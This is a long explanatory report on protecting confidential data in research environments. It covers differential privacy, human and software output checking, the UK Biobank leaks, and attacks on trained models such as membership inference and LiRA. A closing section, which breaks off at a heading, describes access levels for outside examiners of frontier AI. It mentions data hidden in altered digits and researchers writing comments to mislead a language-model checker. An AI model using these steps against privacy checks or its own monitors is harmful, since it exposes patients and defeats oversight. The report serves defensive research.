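Suppose seven patients at a clinic, including Anna, have a certain illness. The clinic sets ε at 0.69, which makes e^ε equal to 2. It adds random noise to the count before publishing it. The noise is zero with probability 1/3, +1 or −1 with probability 1/6 each, and +2 or −2 with probability 1/12 each, with the probability halving at every further step.

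| Published count | Probability if Anna is in the file (true count 7) | Probability if she is not (true count 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| 6 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 7 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 8 | 1/6 | 1/12 |

Any number the clinic might publish is at most twice as probable in one column as in the other. If Anna's employer thought there was an even chance that she was one of the patients, the published count could raise that to at most two in three. This holds even if the employer knows the names of the other six patients and exactly how the clinic generates its noise, so the clinic doesn't need to keep its method secret.

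The protection weakens with each release, but the custodian can calculate by how much. If the clinic publishes two counts that both include Anna, each with an ε of 0.69, the combined ε is 1.39 and the ratio of probabilities can reach 2 × 2 = 4. After ten such counts it can reach 1,024, which leaves hardly any protection. A custodian can set a total ε in advance, called a privacy budget, and divide it among all the results it expects to publish. Asking for the same total in a hundred pieces no longer works, because every answer uses part of the budget.

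Limiting the total makes each count less accurate. If the clinic publishes ten counts and keeps the total within 0.69, it can allow only 0.069 for each. The typical error then rises from 2 patients to about 20, which would make a count of seven useless but would hardly matter for a count of 70,000.

### Would it suit a research enclave?

The largest gap in the US centers' rules is that the current tests depend on researchers to remember what they have released, and no one reliably adds up the output of separate projects. A privacy budget attached to the dataset would fill this gap because it would cover everyone who used the data. The budget would also avoid one of Green and Ritchie's objections to numerical measures of risk, because its guarantee is the same whatever the attacker knows.

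Enclaves have other safeguards, however. Green and Ritchie cite work by Bailie suggesting that a custodian should choose the strength of differential privacy based partly on its other controls. A center that vets its users and reads every output might accept a larger ε than a website open to anyone. But vetting and oaths bind only the researcher, and once she publishes an article, anyone can try to combine its results with others.

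Accuracy is a more serious obstacle, because enclave research often involves small samples and very unequal amounts. If the custodian counts any pay above £200,000 as £200,000 in the earlier example of 50 staff, one person can still change the total by up to that amount, so the noise must be large enough to hide a change of that size. With ε at 0.69 and the standard method, the average pay of 50 people would typically be wrong by about £8,000, compared with about £80 for 5,000 people. Turnover varies much more than pay, so an economist studying a few dozen firms would probably learn nothing from her results.

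A budget also runs out, because each new result researchers need as they explore their data, revise their models and answer referees would leave less for whoever used the dataset next. The custodian would then have to stop releasing results or increase the budget, which means accepting more risk. At the August 2026 meeting with the Census Bureau's leaders, Hart argued that Bureau staff had long presented the choice of ε as a technical matter when it was a policy decision about acceptable risk.

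The best evidence on how much accuracy is lost when data are protected comes from census tables rather than enclave research, and people disagree about what it means. The Bureau used differential privacy for the 2020 census. Abowd and colleagues found that it defeated their attack and kept the figures accurate enough for redrawing voting districts. They concluded that the alternatives, more swapping or withholding more figures, would have either failed to protect people or damaged the data too much. But several of them had helped to build the system they were evaluating, and figures that are accurate enough for voting districts may not be accurate enough for a small village.

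The Commerce Department reached the opposite conclusion in its June 2026 order against noise. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that noise had raised concerns that the statistics were less accurate and less trustworthy. The Bureau also counts swapping as noise, so it can no longer use either its main protection from 2010 or its main protection from 2020 in its official statistics. It acknowledges that its remaining methods, making figures less detailed and withholding them, can mean less data about small areas and groups. According to Hart, one argument for the change is that users can see when a figure is missing or rounded, but not how far noise has moved it.

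Many data specialists object to the order. The Association of Public Data Users (APDU, 2026) says it leaves the Bureau with two of the oldest and crudest methods. Desfontaines, in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, argues that removing a tool does not remove the trade-off between accuracy and privacy. Johnson and Bowen, in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, say the order moves the Bureau closer to the standards of the 1980 census, which the Bureau's own reconstruction work suggests are inadequate. They have a point, since most of the 2010 block tables gave exact counts from the swapped file, and those exact counts made the equations solvable. Less detailed tables would give an attacker fewer equations, but the Bureau would have to remove a lot of detail to make the tables safe.

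For most work at the research centers, which the order does not cover, volume limits and implicit-sample tests are probably better than a full privacy budget, because the outputs are few and the samples often small. Differential privacy has a stronger case when a custodian publishes thousands of detailed counts or lets software answer queries without a checker. The ABS has moved toward differential privacy. *On the connection between the ABS perturbation methodology and differential privacy* (2023) proposes a way to make TableBuilder's noise meet the definition.

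The Census Bureau is now less sure how to measure the combined risk of its publications. Before the order, one principle of its plan for the 2030 census was to track cumulative disclosure risk over time. In August 2026, Hart listed what would replace formal privacy accounting as one of the questions the Bureau had not yet answered.

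## How well does output checking work, and can software do it?

Output checking services publish their response times but almost nothing about how often they make mistakes. The most detailed figures come from OpenSAFELY, the English health records platform whose researchers see only aggregated results.

### Two checkers at OpenSAFELY

A researcher who wants to take results out of OpenSAFELY must first check them herself, then fill in a form explaining what each file shows and what she has done to protect it. OpenSAFELY's *Releasing research outputs from the Level 4 server* lists the file types she may request and limits the size of files and the number of rows in a table.

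Two trained checkers then review the files independently. They see the results she saw, but not the patients' records. They mark each file as approved, approved subject to change, or rejected, and the files leave only when both have approved them. According to the Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025), the checkers are experienced data scientists who have taken a course taught by University of the West of England staff and then passed an exam.

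The Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023) gives figures for the service's first 16 months, from July 2021 to October 2022.

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Requests | 447, rising from under 10 a month to over 40 |
| Files in a typical request | 5 |
| First response within 7 days | 91% |
| First response within 2 days | 49% |
| Reviews that took under 10 minutes | About 55% |
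| Reviews that took under 30 minutes | About 95% |
| Requests refused or sent back | Not given |
| Agreement between the two checkers | Not given |
| Unsafe results released by mistake | Not given |

The review times come from only 75 requests, which checkers timed in the last three months, but they suggest that checking takes little staff time. Even if two checkers each spent half an hour on every request, 40 requests would take them 40 hours in total, about one person's working week. Training, administration and repeat submissions would add to this, but researchers probably spend most of the seven days waiting for a checker to become free.

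The response times cover only the first reply. A researcher whose files need changes must resubmit them and wait again. OpenSAFELY's *Review process for release requests* now gives a target of five working days, or about seven calendar days.

US research centers tell researchers to allow six weeks for output checking, but the centers handle records about firms and often send results through several stages of review. OpenSAFELY also makes its checkers' work easier by limiting what researchers can ask for.

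### The ONS reform

Checking has been slower at other British facilities. *Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs (SACRO)* (Smith, Albashir and colleagues, 2023) reported that it could take more than ten days at some of the busier ones.

For years, the ONS Secure Research Service had three levels of clearance, with stricter requirements for results that researchers wanted to use more widely. In June 2024, ONS replaced them with a single level to try to speed up clearance. Researchers can now keep any cleared result indefinitely and share it within the agreed scope of their project. ADR UK's *New process at the ONS aims to speed up output clearance* (2024) explains that requests had grown in number, range and complexity as the number of projects increased.

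The announcement gives no waiting times from before the change, and ONS does not appear to have published a comparison since. The Bennett Institute put the ONS turnaround at five days in 2023, so the old system may not have been especially slow. The reform could have slowed some requests, if checkers now apply the stricter standard to rough results that a researcher only wants to show a colleague.

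### Nobody knows the error rate

A checker can mistakenly release an unsafe result or refuse a safe one, and none of these services publishes a rate for either mistake. Researchers complain when a safe result is refused, but an unsafe release may never come to light, because someone who uses a published table to learn about a neighbour has no reason to tell the facility.

In 2023 a group of British data organisations, including ONS and OpenSAFELY, agreed that facilities should monitor errors by both people and software. SACRO's *Consensus Statement on the use of Automation when Checking the Disclosure Risk* (2023) suggests counting incidents or tracking how often the first checker stops a result.

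A service with two independent checkers could also estimate how many faults both of them miss. Suppose one checker finds 20 faults in a batch of requests and the other finds 15, of which 12 are the same. The second checker has found 60 percent of the first one's faults. If she also finds 60 percent of all the faults, there are 25 in total. The two have found 23 different faults between them, so they have both missed about two. The number missed is probably higher, since a fault that is hard for one checker to see is likely to be hard for the other. A facility could also plant faulty tables among the real requests and count how many the checkers catch.

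### UK Biobank's data on GitHub

UK Biobank is a charity that holds genetic, lifestyle and health data on 500,000 volunteers. From 2012 it let approved researchers download copies without names or other direct identifiers. They signed an agreement to delete the data when their projects ended, but they worked on their own computers, so nobody checked what they published.

Some researchers accidentally posted UK Biobank participants' data along with their code. Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* describes a Guardian investigation in March 2026 that found dozens of exposures. One file contained hospital diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 people. The Next Web reports that UK Biobank sent the code-sharing site GitHub 80 legal notices between July and December 2025, asking it to remove data.

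These were honest mistakes, and two of the Five Safes, safe people and safe settings, failed to prevent them. The researchers were careless, and they worked in settings that UK Biobank did not control. An output checker would probably have noticed a file of diagnoses in a folder of code, but a custodian that has sent out copies of its data can't make anyone submit their files to a checker. As an automatic substitute, UK Biobank's *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories* has required researchers since 30 April 2026 to scan new files with its audit tool before they post code on GitHub. UK Biobank also suspended a major US university because one researcher there had not taken enough care.

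Sir Rory Collins (2026), UK Biobank's chief executive, told participants that he had no evidence of anyone being identified against their will. The one identification that UK Biobank acknowledges was done for the Guardian, with the participant's cooperation. The lack of evidence is limited reassurance, because UK Biobank would probably not hear about a successful attempt.

### The data for sale

By 2026 most researchers had to work on UK Biobank's own online platform. UK Biobank had blocked downloads of the files it supplied in 2024, but researchers could still download their results. Only a policy and some training discouraged them from altering participants' records and labelling them as results. In March 2026 the privacy campaign group medConfidential warned about this gap. It complained in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) that UK Biobank "claims to be running a TRE, seemingly without output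 checking".

On 14 April an anonymous researcher emailed UK Biobank to report that its data were for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace. Staff found more than 160 listings that mentioned UK Biobank. Most offered figures that were already public or help with analysis, but three appeared to offer records about individual participants, including one that advertised data on all 500,000.

In June, UK Biobank (2026) published an investigation that linked the first listing to a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. According to the project's leader, a postgraduate not registered on the project had used a colleague's login, exported the data and offered them for sale. A temporary employee at Tongji Hospital had done much the same through another researcher's account. UK Biobank linked the third listing to Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital through a screenshot, but the dataset the hospital obtained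 from the seller came from a different project, and nobody has explained how the screenshot got there.

UK Biobank believes that in all three cases someone modified the participants' records and exported them as results, and that nobody bought the data. Much of this relies on the hospitals' statements, which UK Biobank could not independently verify, and the platform's activity logs may be incomplete.

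After the news broke, another informant pointed to a company that trains people in medical data analysis. UK Biobank found a screenshot in the company's teaching materials and linked it to a project at Soochow University. Output checking would not have stopped this, because a screenshot never passes through the release system.

| Exposure | Controls that failed | Would output checking have stopped it? |
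|---|---|---|
| Records posted with code | People and settings | Not for copies that researchers already held |
| Listings linked to Second Xiangya and Tongji | People and settings (borrowed logins), and outputs (no check) | Probably, if the files still looked like individual records |
| Listing linked to Beijing Chao-Yang | Outputs, if UK Biobank is right about the export | Unclear |
| Screenshot in training materials | People and settings | No |

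UK Biobank had already agreed with the government and NHS England in 2025 that it would not put family doctors' records on the platform until it could check outputs. It was buying an automated system to do this when the listings appeared, but it had kept the existing data on the platform without checking outputs.

The government asked UK Biobank to suspend the platform, which also stopped honest researchers' work. UK Biobank's *UKB-RAP* announced a phased reopening from September, at first with no downloads. Manual checking with limited capacity was to follow later in the year, and automated checking by early 2027. UK Biobank also plans to vet researchers and institutions more thoroughly and monitor them more actively, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). The reopening was still in progress in December, when the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting*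 (2026) invited researchers to hear what they could take off the platform.

These incidents are a strong reason to check outputs, but they provide little evidence about how well checkers perform, because UK Biobank had no checkers.

### Mistakes and smuggling

UK Biobank's investigators concluded that any output check should prevent another incident like the one in April. That is reasonable if they mean a large table with one row per person. OpenSAFELY's limit on rows would block such a table before a checker saw it.

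A determined insider could hide data more subtly. Suppose a user asks to release 500 four-digit regression coefficients, having replaced the last digit of each with a digit from someone's medical record. The numbers look plausible, and the counts behind them pass every test. To find the hidden data, the checker would have to rerun the analysis and compare the results.

Few checkers have time for this, and their training mainly covers honest mistakes, such as a table cell that counts only two people. That priority makes sense if Desai and colleagues are right that most breaches by academics are mistakes. Checking also limits how much a dishonest user can steal. Five hundred digits could hold the birth dates and diagnoses of a few dozen people at most, whereas the Xianyu seller advertised records on half a million. Checking can't stop an insider who wants only a few facts from memorising them.

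Facilities can make it harder to smuggle data out by keeping the code that produced each result. OpenSAFELY already logs and publishes its users' code, so an outsider could notice an instruction that alters the last digit of a result. At a facility where users can type numbers into a file by hand, they may leave no such evidence.

### How ACRO and SACRO work

Checkers spend much of their time on routine tests that a computer can do. ACRO is free software that runs these tests while the researcher works. SACRO (Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs) combines ACRO with a viewer for human checkers. *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs*, by Preen, Albashir and colleagues, describes how the two work together.

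The data custodian first sets its disclosure limits in ACRO's settings file. By default, each figure in a table must be based on at least ten people or firms. ACRO also tests for dominance using the p% rule, with p set at 10 percent, and treats zeros as potentially disclosive.

The researcher then writes her analysis in Python, R or Stata, much as usual. To make a table in Python, she types "acro.crosstab" where she would normally type "pandas.crosstab". ACRO produces the table she asked for and a second that shows which cells failed which tests. It marks the whole output as passed, failed or needing review. Negative or missing values lead to a review, because the usual tests may not work on them.

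In one example, a researcher asks for average grant income by year and type of grant. Six of the table's 24 cells have fewer than ten contributors, and one or two large contributors dominate a seventh. ACRO blanks all seven if she has switched on automatic suppression. It can also recalculate the totals without the blanked cells, so that nobody can recover a missing number by subtraction.

The researcher can rework the table, withdraw it, or request an exception and give her reasons. When she has finished, ACRO saves the outputs she has chosen, along with a record of the tests and a digital fingerprint of each file that would reveal any later change.

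A human checker opens the record in the viewer, where the failed cells appear in red beside the researcher's comments. The checker approves or rejects each output and can override the software's result. The viewer then packages the approved files for release. Researchers can also submit outputs that ACRO cannot assess, which the checker must examine manually.

A pass means only that the output has met the minimum tests. For a regression, ACRO checks that there are at least ten more observations than estimated quantities. The economist's regression from earlier would pass easily with 400 firms, even if only two were near the factory and a reader could work out one firm's turnover. Preen and colleagues plan to add a test for small groups in regressions. Trained machine learning models need a separate tool.

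ACRO also does not compare one output with another, so it would pass both of the averages that reveal the director's pay. Smith and colleagues call differencing a major problem that no facility has solved satisfactorily. Software could eventually detect it better than people can, because it could search every table a facility has released. But it would need a record of who was in each sample, and facilities do not usually keep this in a form that a computer can compare.

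### What the trials found

OpenSAFELY and four Scottish facilities helped develop SACRO in 2023. The most informative test was at one of the Scottish sites, the Grampian Data Safe Haven, where staff ran ACRO on outputs from past projects and compared the results with the human checkers' decisions. They found ACRO easy to use and as accurate as a human checker at flagging possible problems.

Smith and colleagues report this without giving the number of outputs, faults found or false alarms. The comparison treats the human decisions as correct, so it could not reveal faults that the original checkers missed. The site was a partner in the project, so an independent test would be more convincing.

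The software has spread slowly. Smith and colleagues expected most UK facilities to have it by the end of 2025. Preen and colleagues name several organisations that are deploying it, including Public Health Scotland, the SAIL Databank in Wales and the Clinical Practice Research Datalink, which holds family doctors' records. But Elizabeth Green, a member of the SACRO team and co-author of the Five Safes review, wrote in 2026 that data services and researchers were only beginning to try it in their own work.

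In those trials, ACRO did not run properly for some researchers because their statistical software was too old. It also could not interpret a Stata command that others used to prepare data and run a regression in one step, until they split the command in two. Green's team was still surveying researchers about waiting times and their views of SACRO. Four more research projects will test SACRO, according to DARE UK's *Semi-automated Checking of Research Outputs and Support for AI (SACRO)*. There are no published figures yet on time saved or errors avoided.

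### One checker, or none?

The organisations behind the consensus statement want software to assist checkers, not replace them. At least one person would still look at every output, but a facility could use one checker instead of two. They consider removing human oversight neither feasible nor desirable, because the risk often depends on context. For example, software that only counts people would release a table showing that all 12 employees of a firm have had treatment for depression.

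Members of the public the SACRO team consulted worried that checkers might concentrate less when the software had found no problems. This is a good reason to measure errors before removing the second checker, because a tired checker who trusts the software adds little protection. Checkers most need to look for the faults that ACRO can't detect.

The time savings may also be smaller than they look. In OpenSAFELY's sample, reviews that took less than 20 minutes accounted for only 40 percent of the checkers' time, so software that handled all of them would still leave more than half the work.

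The case for fuller automation is stronger at UK Biobank. More than 22,000 researchers in 60 countries have used its data, according to BMJ Group's *Protecting health data at UK Biobank*. The number of requests might be manageable. If two checkers each spent ten minutes on every request, 2,000 requests a month would occupy about four full-time staff. File size is a bigger problem, because the results of a genetic study can run to millions of rows, too many for anyone to read one by one.

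UK Biobank's planned system also has a narrower task than ACRO. It is meant to detect individual participants' records in a file of results, whereas ACRO judges whether a small count could identify someone. Software can detect unaltered records well by comparing them with the originals. But UK Biobank believes the people behind the April listings modified the data before listing it, so the system will also have to recognise records that someone has tried to disguise.

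Some systems already work without human checkers. DataSHIELD, a set of tools for analysing data held at several sites, lets researchers run a restricted set of commands without seeing the records. Fixed rules decide what each command can return. Researchers don't have to wait for a checker, but they can run only the analyses that the tools allow. Preen and colleagues also point out that some of DataSHIELD's rules are looser than standard practice. For example, it permits maximum and minimum values, which can be one person's answer.

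Language models might eventually handle some of the cases that fixed rules cannot, since they can read a researcher's code and explanation as well as the numbers. No one seems to have published a trial of a language model as an output checker. A facility that wanted to try one would have to run it inside the secure environment and allow for users who write comments to mislead it. The facility could start with outputs from past projects, as Grampian did, but add some with known faults to measure what the model and the human checkers each miss.

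## Can a machine learning model trained on confidential data be released?

Suppose researchers use patients' records in a trusted research environment to train a model that predicts who will need intensive care. Hospitals can use the model only if it leaves the environment, so it becomes an output that someone must check.

A checker cannot read a trained model the way they read a table, because the model may have millions of weights, usually in a file format that people cannot read, and a single weight seldom means anything by itself. The file can also contain the researcher's settings, variable names and sometimes part of the training data, according to *Disclosure Control of Machine Learning Models from Trusted Research Environments (TRE)* (Jefferson, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues, 2021).

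British checkers usually treat regression coefficients as safe, but Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues explain in *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* why a model's resemblance to a large regression is misleading. Statisticians use a regression to find out whether tall people are better at basketball in general, while developers train a model to predict how good one particular person will be. The model's many weights let it fit unusual people closely.

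A model file also gives a dishonest user more room to hide data. A user could replace the last digit of each number with a digit of confidential data. This would hide only 500 digits in 500 regression coefficients, but ten million in a model with ten million weights, and would hardly affect the model's predictions. Ritchie and colleagues take this threat seriously for models, although they largely dismiss it for ordinary statistics. They found no clear advice on how a facility should look for hidden data.

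### Models that store records outright

Some types of model cannot work without their training records. A k-nearest neighbours model predicts a patient's outcome by finding the most similar patients in its training data, so the model file must include their records. A support vector machine draws a boundary between two groups, such as patients who survived and patients who died, and keeps the records that determine the boundary's position.

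DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022) uses a support vector machine trained on public, anonymised hospital data to demonstrate the problem. The model contained exact copies of 441 of the 798 patient records, and deleting them would have broken it. In a scenario based on this test, the facility refuses to release the model openly, and the researchers must choose another type of model or let users query this one through a secure service.

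A researcher may not realise that saving some types of model also saves patients' records. This leak is the easiest to prevent, because a checker needs to know only the type of model.

### Working out whose record was used

Other models do not store records but can still respond differently to data from the people they were trained on. This often results from overfitting, where a model learns the quirks of its training data as well as the general pattern. Its predictions for those people tend to be more confident. In a membership inference attack, someone uses such differences to test whether a given person's record was in the training data.

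The fact that someone's records were used to train a model can itself be confidential. DARE UK gives an invented example of a model that predicts which drug users will become insolvent. Everyone in the training data used drugs. The model gives a probability of insolvency close to 75 or 25 percent for people in the training data and about 50 percent for everyone else. A recruitment agency obtains the model and enters a job applicant's details. If the result is 74.9 percent, the agency concludes that the applicant was in the training data and therefore uses drugs.

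Real models rarely separate people so neatly, and most people an attacker might test were not in the training data. Suppose a model was trained on 100 of a town's 10,000 residents. The table compares two versions of an attack, one that flags people readily and one that flags only the clearest cases.

| | Flags 80% of members and 20% of others | Flags 10% of members and 0.1% of others |
|---|---|---|
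| Members flagged | 80 | 10 |
| Others flagged | 1,980 | About 10 |
| Chance that a flagged person is a member | 4% | About 50% |

The first attack finds most of the members but is nearly useless, because 96 percent of the people it flags are not members. The second misses 90 members but is far more dangerous to the ten it finds. A checker should therefore give less weight to an attack's average performance than to whether it can identify a few people with confidence.

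A model's high confidence about a patient's outcome is weak evidence that her record was in the training data, since some outcomes are easy to predict without it. The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) accounts for this by training many imitations of the model, called shadow models, some with the patient's record and some without. Suppose the real model gives her actual outcome a probability of 95 percent. If the shadow models trained without her record also give about 95 percent, the attacker has learned nothing. If they give about 70 percent and those trained with her record give about 95, her record was probably in the training data.

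An attacker who already knows part of someone's record can also try to infer the rest, which is called attribute inference. In another of DARE UK's invented examples, the 200 records used to train a cancer model include that of a member of parliament whose age, smoking, asthma and diabetes are public knowledge. The attacker tries all 20 combinations of weight and blood pressure. The model's confidence is 93.8 percent for one combination and no more than 57.7 percent for any other, so the attacker infers that the first combination is the politician's.

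These examples show what is possible but not how often it happens. DARE UK's team searched the literature in 2022 and found no data breach that came from a trained model. They attributed this to such models being new, particularly in health. An attack of this kind would also be hard to notice, since the attacker only has to use the model.

### What facilities knew

Before the 2021 paper, members of Jefferson's team interviewed staff at 14 British and six foreign facilities about how they checked models. None of the facilities had mature procedures or tools, or a good understanding of the problem. They relied partly on manual checks, which Jefferson and colleagues thought were probably inadequate.

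The interviews are now old, and members of the same research group have since built tools to fill the gap. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) describes SACRO-ML, free software separate from the ACRO tool for tables and regressions. It warns researchers about risky settings before they train a model, then attacks the finished model to test what confidential data it leaks.

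### Safer settings during training

A decision tree sorts people by a series of questions, such as whether a patient is over 60, until each person is in a final group. The standard software lets a final group contain one person. The tree's prediction for that group is then that person's outcome, so the group is much like a table cell with a count of one.

With SACRO-ML, the facility writes its limits, such as a minimum of five people in every final group, into a file that researchers can't change. A researcher trains her model much as usual, and the software corrects settings outside the limits where it can and warns her about the rest. She can override it, but the checker will see that she did. The software refuses to train k-nearest neighbours models and uses differentially private versions of some other types.

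The software also saves a copy of the model as soon as training ends. In one test, a researcher trained a model with a minimum group size of two, then changed the recorded setting to ten to make the model look safe. The software compared the altered model with the saved copy and recommended against release.

### Reading the attack scores

Safe settings do not guarantee a safe model, because the risk also depends on the data. DARE UK therefore recommends that the facility withhold some records from the researchers. Staff run both these records and the training records through the finished model, then test whether an attack can tell the two sets apart.

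SACRO-ML includes LiRA and a "worst-case" attack, which learns from the model's actual predictions on records that were used to train it and records that were not. An outsider would rarely have that much information, so a real attacker might fail even if this attack succeeds. If it fails, the checker has good reason to be reassured but no guarantee, because the attack uses only the model's predictions, and someone with the whole model file could also examine the weights.

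The checker receives a report with several metrics, the most familiar of which is the AUC. This is the probability that the attack gives a random training record a higher score than a random unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 means the attack does no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means it always scores the training record higher.

The AUC can be low even when some people are at high risk. DARE UK gives the example of an attack on 100 training records and 100 unseen ones. The attack gives ten training records a score of 1, ten unseen records a score of 0, and the other 180 random scores. The AUC is about 0.6, which could easily happen by chance with so few records, yet the attack has exposed ten people with certainty. SACRO-ML therefore also compares the share of training records among the highest scores with the share among the lowest. In this example, the top ten are all training records and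 the bottom ten include none, so the difference is 1, the largest possible.

To test for attribute inference, the software compares how often the attack correctly guesses a missing value in training records and in unseen records. A good model will always allow some correct guesses about people outside the training data, because it has learned how traits are related. Only a higher success rate on the training records suggests that the model is leaking information about the people in them.

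None of these scores has an agreed threshold for passing. Ritchie and colleagues say this is partly because computer scientists usually ask how often an attacker would be right, while custodians also worry about someone wrongly believing they have identified a patient, since that mistake can also damage public trust.

### Can cheap checks replace the attacks?

LiRA takes a lot of computation, since a checker may have to train 100 shadow models to test one real model. Preen and Smith (2025), in *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models*, looked for quicker ways to spot the riskiest models. They studied decision trees and two methods that combine many trees, random forests and XGBoost.

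They used six datasets, including records of intensive care patients, heart failure patients and liver patients in India. The four whose sizes they report had between 583 and 5,000 records. They tried about 73,600 combinations of dataset, model type and settings, and attacked each one with LiRA on ten random splits of the data.

The settings that were riskiest on one dataset tended to be riskiest on the others. Preen and Smith used the intensive care data to derive a few simple rules for recognising the riskiest fifth of settings, then tried them on the other five datasets. One rule flags a decision tree that applies many tests in a row and allows very small groups. On average, the rules correctly classified 91 percent of settings for decision trees, 95 percent for random forests and 94 percent for XGBoost.

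Those figures slightly overstate how well the rules work, because calling every setting "low risk" would be right 80 percent of the time. A better measure is the share of risky settings the rules flagged, which was 78 to 98 percent across the new datasets. A researcher can apply the rules before training a model, usually with little loss in model performance. On one dataset, avoiding the flagged random forest settings lowered the best model's AUC by only 0.005, while the attack's AUC fell by 0.13.

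Preen and Smith also tested three quick checks on finished models, adapted from the rules for tables and regressions. A model fails if it has too many adjustable numbers for the size of its data, if too few people share the same prediction, or if it ever gives an outcome a probability of practically zero. Models that failed the checks nearly always showed some weakness under LiRA, but so did many that passed. A facility can therefore use the checks to reject a model quickly, but not to show that one is safe.

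The study is less informative about how much danger the models posed. The riskiest fifth is a relative category that would exist even if every model were harmless. When Preen and Smith tested whether LiRA could identify members with very few false positives, at most 451 of the 73,600 combinations gave a result that chance could not easily explain. However, such results are hard to establish with small datasets, and the score that compares the two extremes did usually show a real difference. The rules are worth using because they take almost no effort to apply, but they may not apply to neural networks, which the study did not cover.

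### Refuse, release or keep inside

A facility can refuse to release a risky model. This protects the patients but wastes the researchers' work, so they may prefer to retrain with safer settings or a different type of model.

The facility can also release the model under conditions. DARE UK recommends a licence that forbids users to attack the model or use it for anything other than its intended purpose. The recruitment agency would be in breach if it had signed one, but somebody would still have to discover the breach. A licence makes most sense for a few known users, such as hospitals, because nobody can recall a model once copies have spread. DARE UK also warns that data protection law may apply to the model itself, in which case recipients may take on legal duties towards the people in the training data.

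A third possibility is to keep the model on a secure server and let users send it questions. Hotchkiss, Squires and Thompson, in *Enabling AI Research within a Trusted Research Environment*, report making it possible to deploy models inside such a facility. Users never get the weights or any stored records, but they can still attack the model through its answers. The attack on the member of parliament took only 20 questions, so a limit of a few hundred a day would not have stopped it. The server could make such an attack harder by leaving out the confidence score, although doctors may need it. DARE UK advises facilities to have an outside party test the limits they set.

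Finally, researchers can train the model with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the result. This is the only option with a mathematical guarantee, which still holds after the weights are public. But the added noise can make the model less accurate, and the guarantee is weaker for groups. If one person's record can change the probability of a given result by at most a factor of two, the records of a family of four can change it by up to a factor of 16. Preen and Smith cite a review that found ordinary methods of preventing overfitting often work better in practice.

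When a model stores records, the sensible choice is to host it on a secure server or use a different type of model. For most other models, the decision to release depends on the attack scores and on who will hold the model. Facilities can check each model carefully because a project may produce hundreds of tables but usually only one final model.

### Guidance and practice in 2026

*How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent British guidance. Its framework, RELEASE-AI, follows a project through six phases: design, governance, development, evaluation, disclosure control and release. Each of its 28 statements assigns a task to a particular role, such as the researcher or the facility's operator, and ranks it as something they must, should or could do. The framework also sorts projects into tiers by how likely an attack is and how much harm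 a leak could do, so a public model trained on HIV patients' data would need much stricter checks than one that a single hospital uses to forecast demand for beds.

An earlier poster from the project, *Practical guide to Artificial Intelligence risks and mitigations for Trusted Research Environments* (2025), groups models by what they produce rather than by how they learn. Staff who encounter an unfamiliar model need only agree with the researchers on its group, which determines the checks. This should help generalist checkers, who can't keep up with every new method.

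Some facilities already assess models before releasing them. The University of Dundee's Health Informatics Centre (HIC) asks about models at the start of a project. According to HIC's *Disclosure control of AI/ML models*, a technical expert later attacks the finished model with full access to its weights, and the centre bases its release decision on the worst-case results. HIC warns that this process takes longer than an ordinary request. It also counts moving a model between projects inside the facility as a release.

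*Eastern England SDE Researcher Model Disclosure Control SOP* (2026) requires researchers to document a model's purpose and training before they ask to export it. Checkers then use the SACRO-ML results to decide whether to release the model, ask for changes or judge the risk too high. DARE UK gave the Eastern England Secure Data Environment £393,725 to develop this and related work, and its *VISTA* credits the project with making previously unfeasible research possible. Because DARE UK is assessing work it funded, an independent count of models released, refused and later attacked would be more useful.

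### Language models trained on medical notes

These procedures fit language models less well. A hospital might fine-tune an existing language model (train it further) on doctors' notes so that it can draft discharge letters. The notes are full of names, dates and unusual events, and the model could repeat a passage from them word for word.

Avoiding overfitting may not be enough to prevent this. Jefferson and colleagues cite research that recovered training examples from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and found that such models can memorise sensitive text even without overfitting. Ritchie and colleagues left language models out of their 2023 advice because they thought them less suited to development in trusted research environments.

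The current version of SACRO-ML, released in September 2026, attacks classification models, which choose among fixed categories. A checker could use it on a language model that only labels notes, for example by whether the patient has had a fall. SACRO-ML has no standard attack for a model that writes letters, so a facility that relies on it would need another test. Staff could plant invented patients in the training notes and then try to make the model repeat their details. A model that repeated them could also leak real patients' details, but a failed attempt would show only that the staff's prompts hadn't worked.

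For now, it is safest to keep such a model inside the environment or on a secure server that only the hospital's staff can use. Staff are already allowed to read patients' notes, but not necessarily every patient's, so the server would still need to control who can ask what. If the hospital wants to share the model more widely, DARE UK's general advice for models that might memorise their data is to train them with differential privacy or on data that no longer describe individuals.

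## How could outsiders examine a frontier AI model without taking its weights?

A hospital can keep a risky model on its own server because only its own staff need it. A company with a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, has a harder problem because the model is secret and the people who should examine it are outsiders. The company could let them work on the model inside something like a trusted research environment, but it would first have to decide how much of the model they may see.

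### Levels of access

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British security think tank RUSI, describes three levels of access.

With black-box access, an examiner sends the model questions and reads its answers, as a customer would. She can find out whether the model will explain how to culture a dangerous virus and whether a cleverly worded question gets past its safeguards, but she can't see how it arrived at an answer.

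With grey-box access, she can also see some of the model's internal workings or adjust it. She might see the probability it gave to each possible next word, which could show that it nearly answered a question it refused. She might also fine-tune it to test whether a little extra training brings back an ability the company thought it had removed.

White-box access covers everything, including the weights, the activations, the training data and the company's internal documents. The activations are the numbers that each layer of the model passes to the next while it produces an answer, and an examiner can search them for signs of information that the answer leaves out. This level of access reveals the most, but companies are also most reluctant to grant it, because anyone who can read all the weights may be able to copy them.

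### Are the answers enough?

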